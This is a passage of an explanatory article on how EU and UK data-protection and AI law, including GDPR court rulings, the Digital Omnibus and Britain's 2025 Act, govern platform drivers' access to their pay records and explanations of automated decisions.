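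The high-risk rules, including Article 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) criticises the amendments for weakening the Act before its main safeguards fully apply. Articles 85 and 86 formally kept the original date, so workers can already complain about practices the Act bans outright, such as most uses of software that infers employees' emotions. Article 86 is much harder to use before December 2027 because it depends on the postponed rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

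Even then, private companies' existing systems will largely be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. Programs that follow only rules written by people don't count as AI under the Act. If people wrote all the rules in Uber's fraud software, the Act may not cover it, but the Platform Work Directive would.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

For now, most European drivers who want to know how software assessed them rely on the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found she might not be able to pay. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, refused to explain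 the check properly, citing trade secrets.

The court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, if Uber's software flagged a driver for five cancelled trips, Uber might explain that it would not have flagged the driver for three. A driver who had cancelled two of the five because of a closed road would then know that the closure had led to the flag.

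A dishonest driver could also use such an answer to work out roughly how many trips to cancel. The court allowed companies to withhold some information, but not to decide alone what to withhold. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. In 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court had already refused to accept trade secrecy as a blanket excuse, but the Court of Justice's interpretation binds courts across the EU.

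If only a judge sees a secret rule, people may never connect it to the mistake it caused. The judge can check whether the company has a reason to keep the rule confidential, but is unlikely to know that a road was closed that evening. The driver may know about the closure, but doesn't see the part of the rule that caused the mistake.

### When a company may refuse an access request

Under current EU law, people can request their data without explaining why they want it. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *FT v DW* that a dentist had to give a patient a free first copy of his records, even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. Much the same reasoning applies to a driver who requests data as evidence about pay.

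The GDPR lets companies refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, or charge for them. In *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 19 March 2026 that even a first request can be abusive if its sole purpose is to create a claim for compensation. A man living in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later, according to the court's press release, *A request for access to one’s own personal data may be considered* (2026). The optician refused and accused him of doing this repeatedly to obtain compensation.

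The ruling gives platforms little help in refusing drivers' requests. datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, describes the threshold for refusal as strict and narrow. The court also confirmed that violating the right of access can itself entitle a person to damages, as eh.at's *Access, Abuse, Damages* explains, so a company that refuses a genuine request risks having to pay them. A driver who wants trip records would be content with a complete answer, unlike someone running the scheme the optician alleged, who would hope for a refusal or a mistake.

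The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and technology law proposed in November 2025, would go further. It would let companies treat an access request as excessive if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies would also need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the person would still have to be abusing the right. But the wording would give platforms a new argument, because checking pay for a union claim is arguably a purpose other than data protection.

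The member states have resisted some of this. Their June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), replaces the phrase about other purposes with a requirement that the company demonstrate an "abusive intention", and appears to drop the easier standard of proof. But two of the draft's examples of abuse could cause trouble for unions. One is a large number of nearly identical requests, which is how a union would normally collect comparable records, although the draft requires that their sole intent be to harm the company. The other is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a platform might accuse drivers of if they are already suing it.

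The same package would change the rule on automated decisions. Companies can currently make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract. The Commission's proposal would allow this even where a person could have made the decision. Turki reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this change to the Amsterdam fraud case and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. They are probably right that it would have helped Uber defend using software to remove drivers. But the proposal keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so Uber could still have lost because it had told drivers that its decisions were final.

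The June draft restored the current wording that people have a right not to be subject to such decisions, but kept the explanation that a decision can be automated even if a human could make it. The member states agreed their final position later, on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing rules on access and automated decisions remain in force.

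### The cost of answering

Companies have some reason to want limits on access requests. Another commentary on Mondaq reports that many organisations are receiving more requests meant to pressure them in a dispute. A dismissed employee who asks for every email that mentions them can force a small employer to search years of correspondence and remove other people's data. The request may be more useful to the employee as leverage than for the information it produces. The Commission expects its package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers far more than access requests.

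EDRi (2026) replies that the changes would weaken "a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination, and profiling". BEUC, a consumer organisation, asks legislators to reject the restrictions on access in its position paper *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*. The trade union institute's researchers stress that employers already control most of the evidence, and one of them, Aida Ponce Del Castillo, warned that a worker can be "right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it". The Commission proposed the changes without a full impact assessment, so it has no good estimate of how many useful requests they would block.

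The cost argument is strongest for emails and weakest for trip records. Once a company has written a program to export tables from its databases, a thousand requests need not cost much more than a hundred. Legislators could limit expensive searches of correspondence and still require companies to release database records in full. The Commission's wording depends on the person's purpose instead of the cost, so it could block a cheap request made for a union and still allow an expensive one.

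### Britain's 2025 Act

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a person who asks a British company for their personal data is entitled only to what the company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. The company can also pause the deadline for responding while it waits for clarification it reasonably needs. An earlier bill would have let companies refuse "vexatious" requests, but it failed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election, and the new Act does not include that power.

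The search limit should make little difference to trip records, which a platform can easily find. It could matter more to a driver whom Uber has removed, because the best evidence of whether anyone really considered the case may be in reviewers' notes and chat messages, which are harder to search.

The Act also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions from February 2026. Companies can now generally make these decisions without showing consent, legal authorisation or necessity for a contract, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health information. They must still tell people about significant decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if asked. A British driver in the position of those removed in Amsterdam would now have to show that Uber had failed to provide these safeguards, not just that software had made the decision.

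Other parts of the Act help affected people. Since June 2026, organisations have had to make it easier to complain about their use of personal data, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. In a dispute over an access request, a court can inspect the withheld information before deciding whether the person may see it.

### One driver's pay records in three places

A driver may want two years of trip records so that her union can check whether dynamic pay has reduced her earnings. Her rights to those records in December 2026 depend on where she works.

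| What she needs | EU state that has fully adopted the directive | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her trip and pay records | Access request | Access request | Access request, subject to a reasonable search |
| An explanation of her pay | Main factors and their importance, even if a person took part | Meaningful information if the decision was solely automated and significant | Information about significant, solely automated decisions |
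| Details of the software for her union | A right to detailed information and evaluation results | No equivalent right yet | No equivalent right |
| Protection from retaliation | Specific protection for using platform workers' rights | General employment law | General protection for union activity |

In all three places, the company normally has a month to answer her access request and can take two more months if the request is complex. Even then, she may not learn what passengers paid. The British auditors could calculate Uber's take rate because Uber's files included fares, but a company could argue that a fare is the passenger's data rather than the driver's. Unlike Colorado's law, the directive does not expressly require platforms to disclose fares to drivers.

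The explanation is hardest to get in the Netherlands, where she would first have to show that setting her pay is a solely automated decision with a significant effect. That question is also part of the collective action over dynamic pay in Amsterdam. The directive would also help her once a case is in court, by letting judges order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. The Dutch government has not yet introduced the national rules for this.

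If the EU adopts the Commission's wording, the company could refuse her request by arguing that she wants to pursue a pay claim. She might well defeat that argument, but a regulator or court could take years to decide. Under the member states' June draft, the company would have to prove an abusive intention. She would be safer asking for the records before her union sued, because the company could hardly accuse her of trying to disrupt a lawsuit that had not yet begun.

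Refusals would also distort the union's evidence. If 1,000 members asked for their records and the company refused them all, one in ten might successfully challenge the refusal, leaving the union with 100 files. As with the Shipt shoppers, these would probably come disproportionately from people who felt they had lost money. The company could then fairly object that the sample was unrepresentative, even though its refusals had helped make it so.
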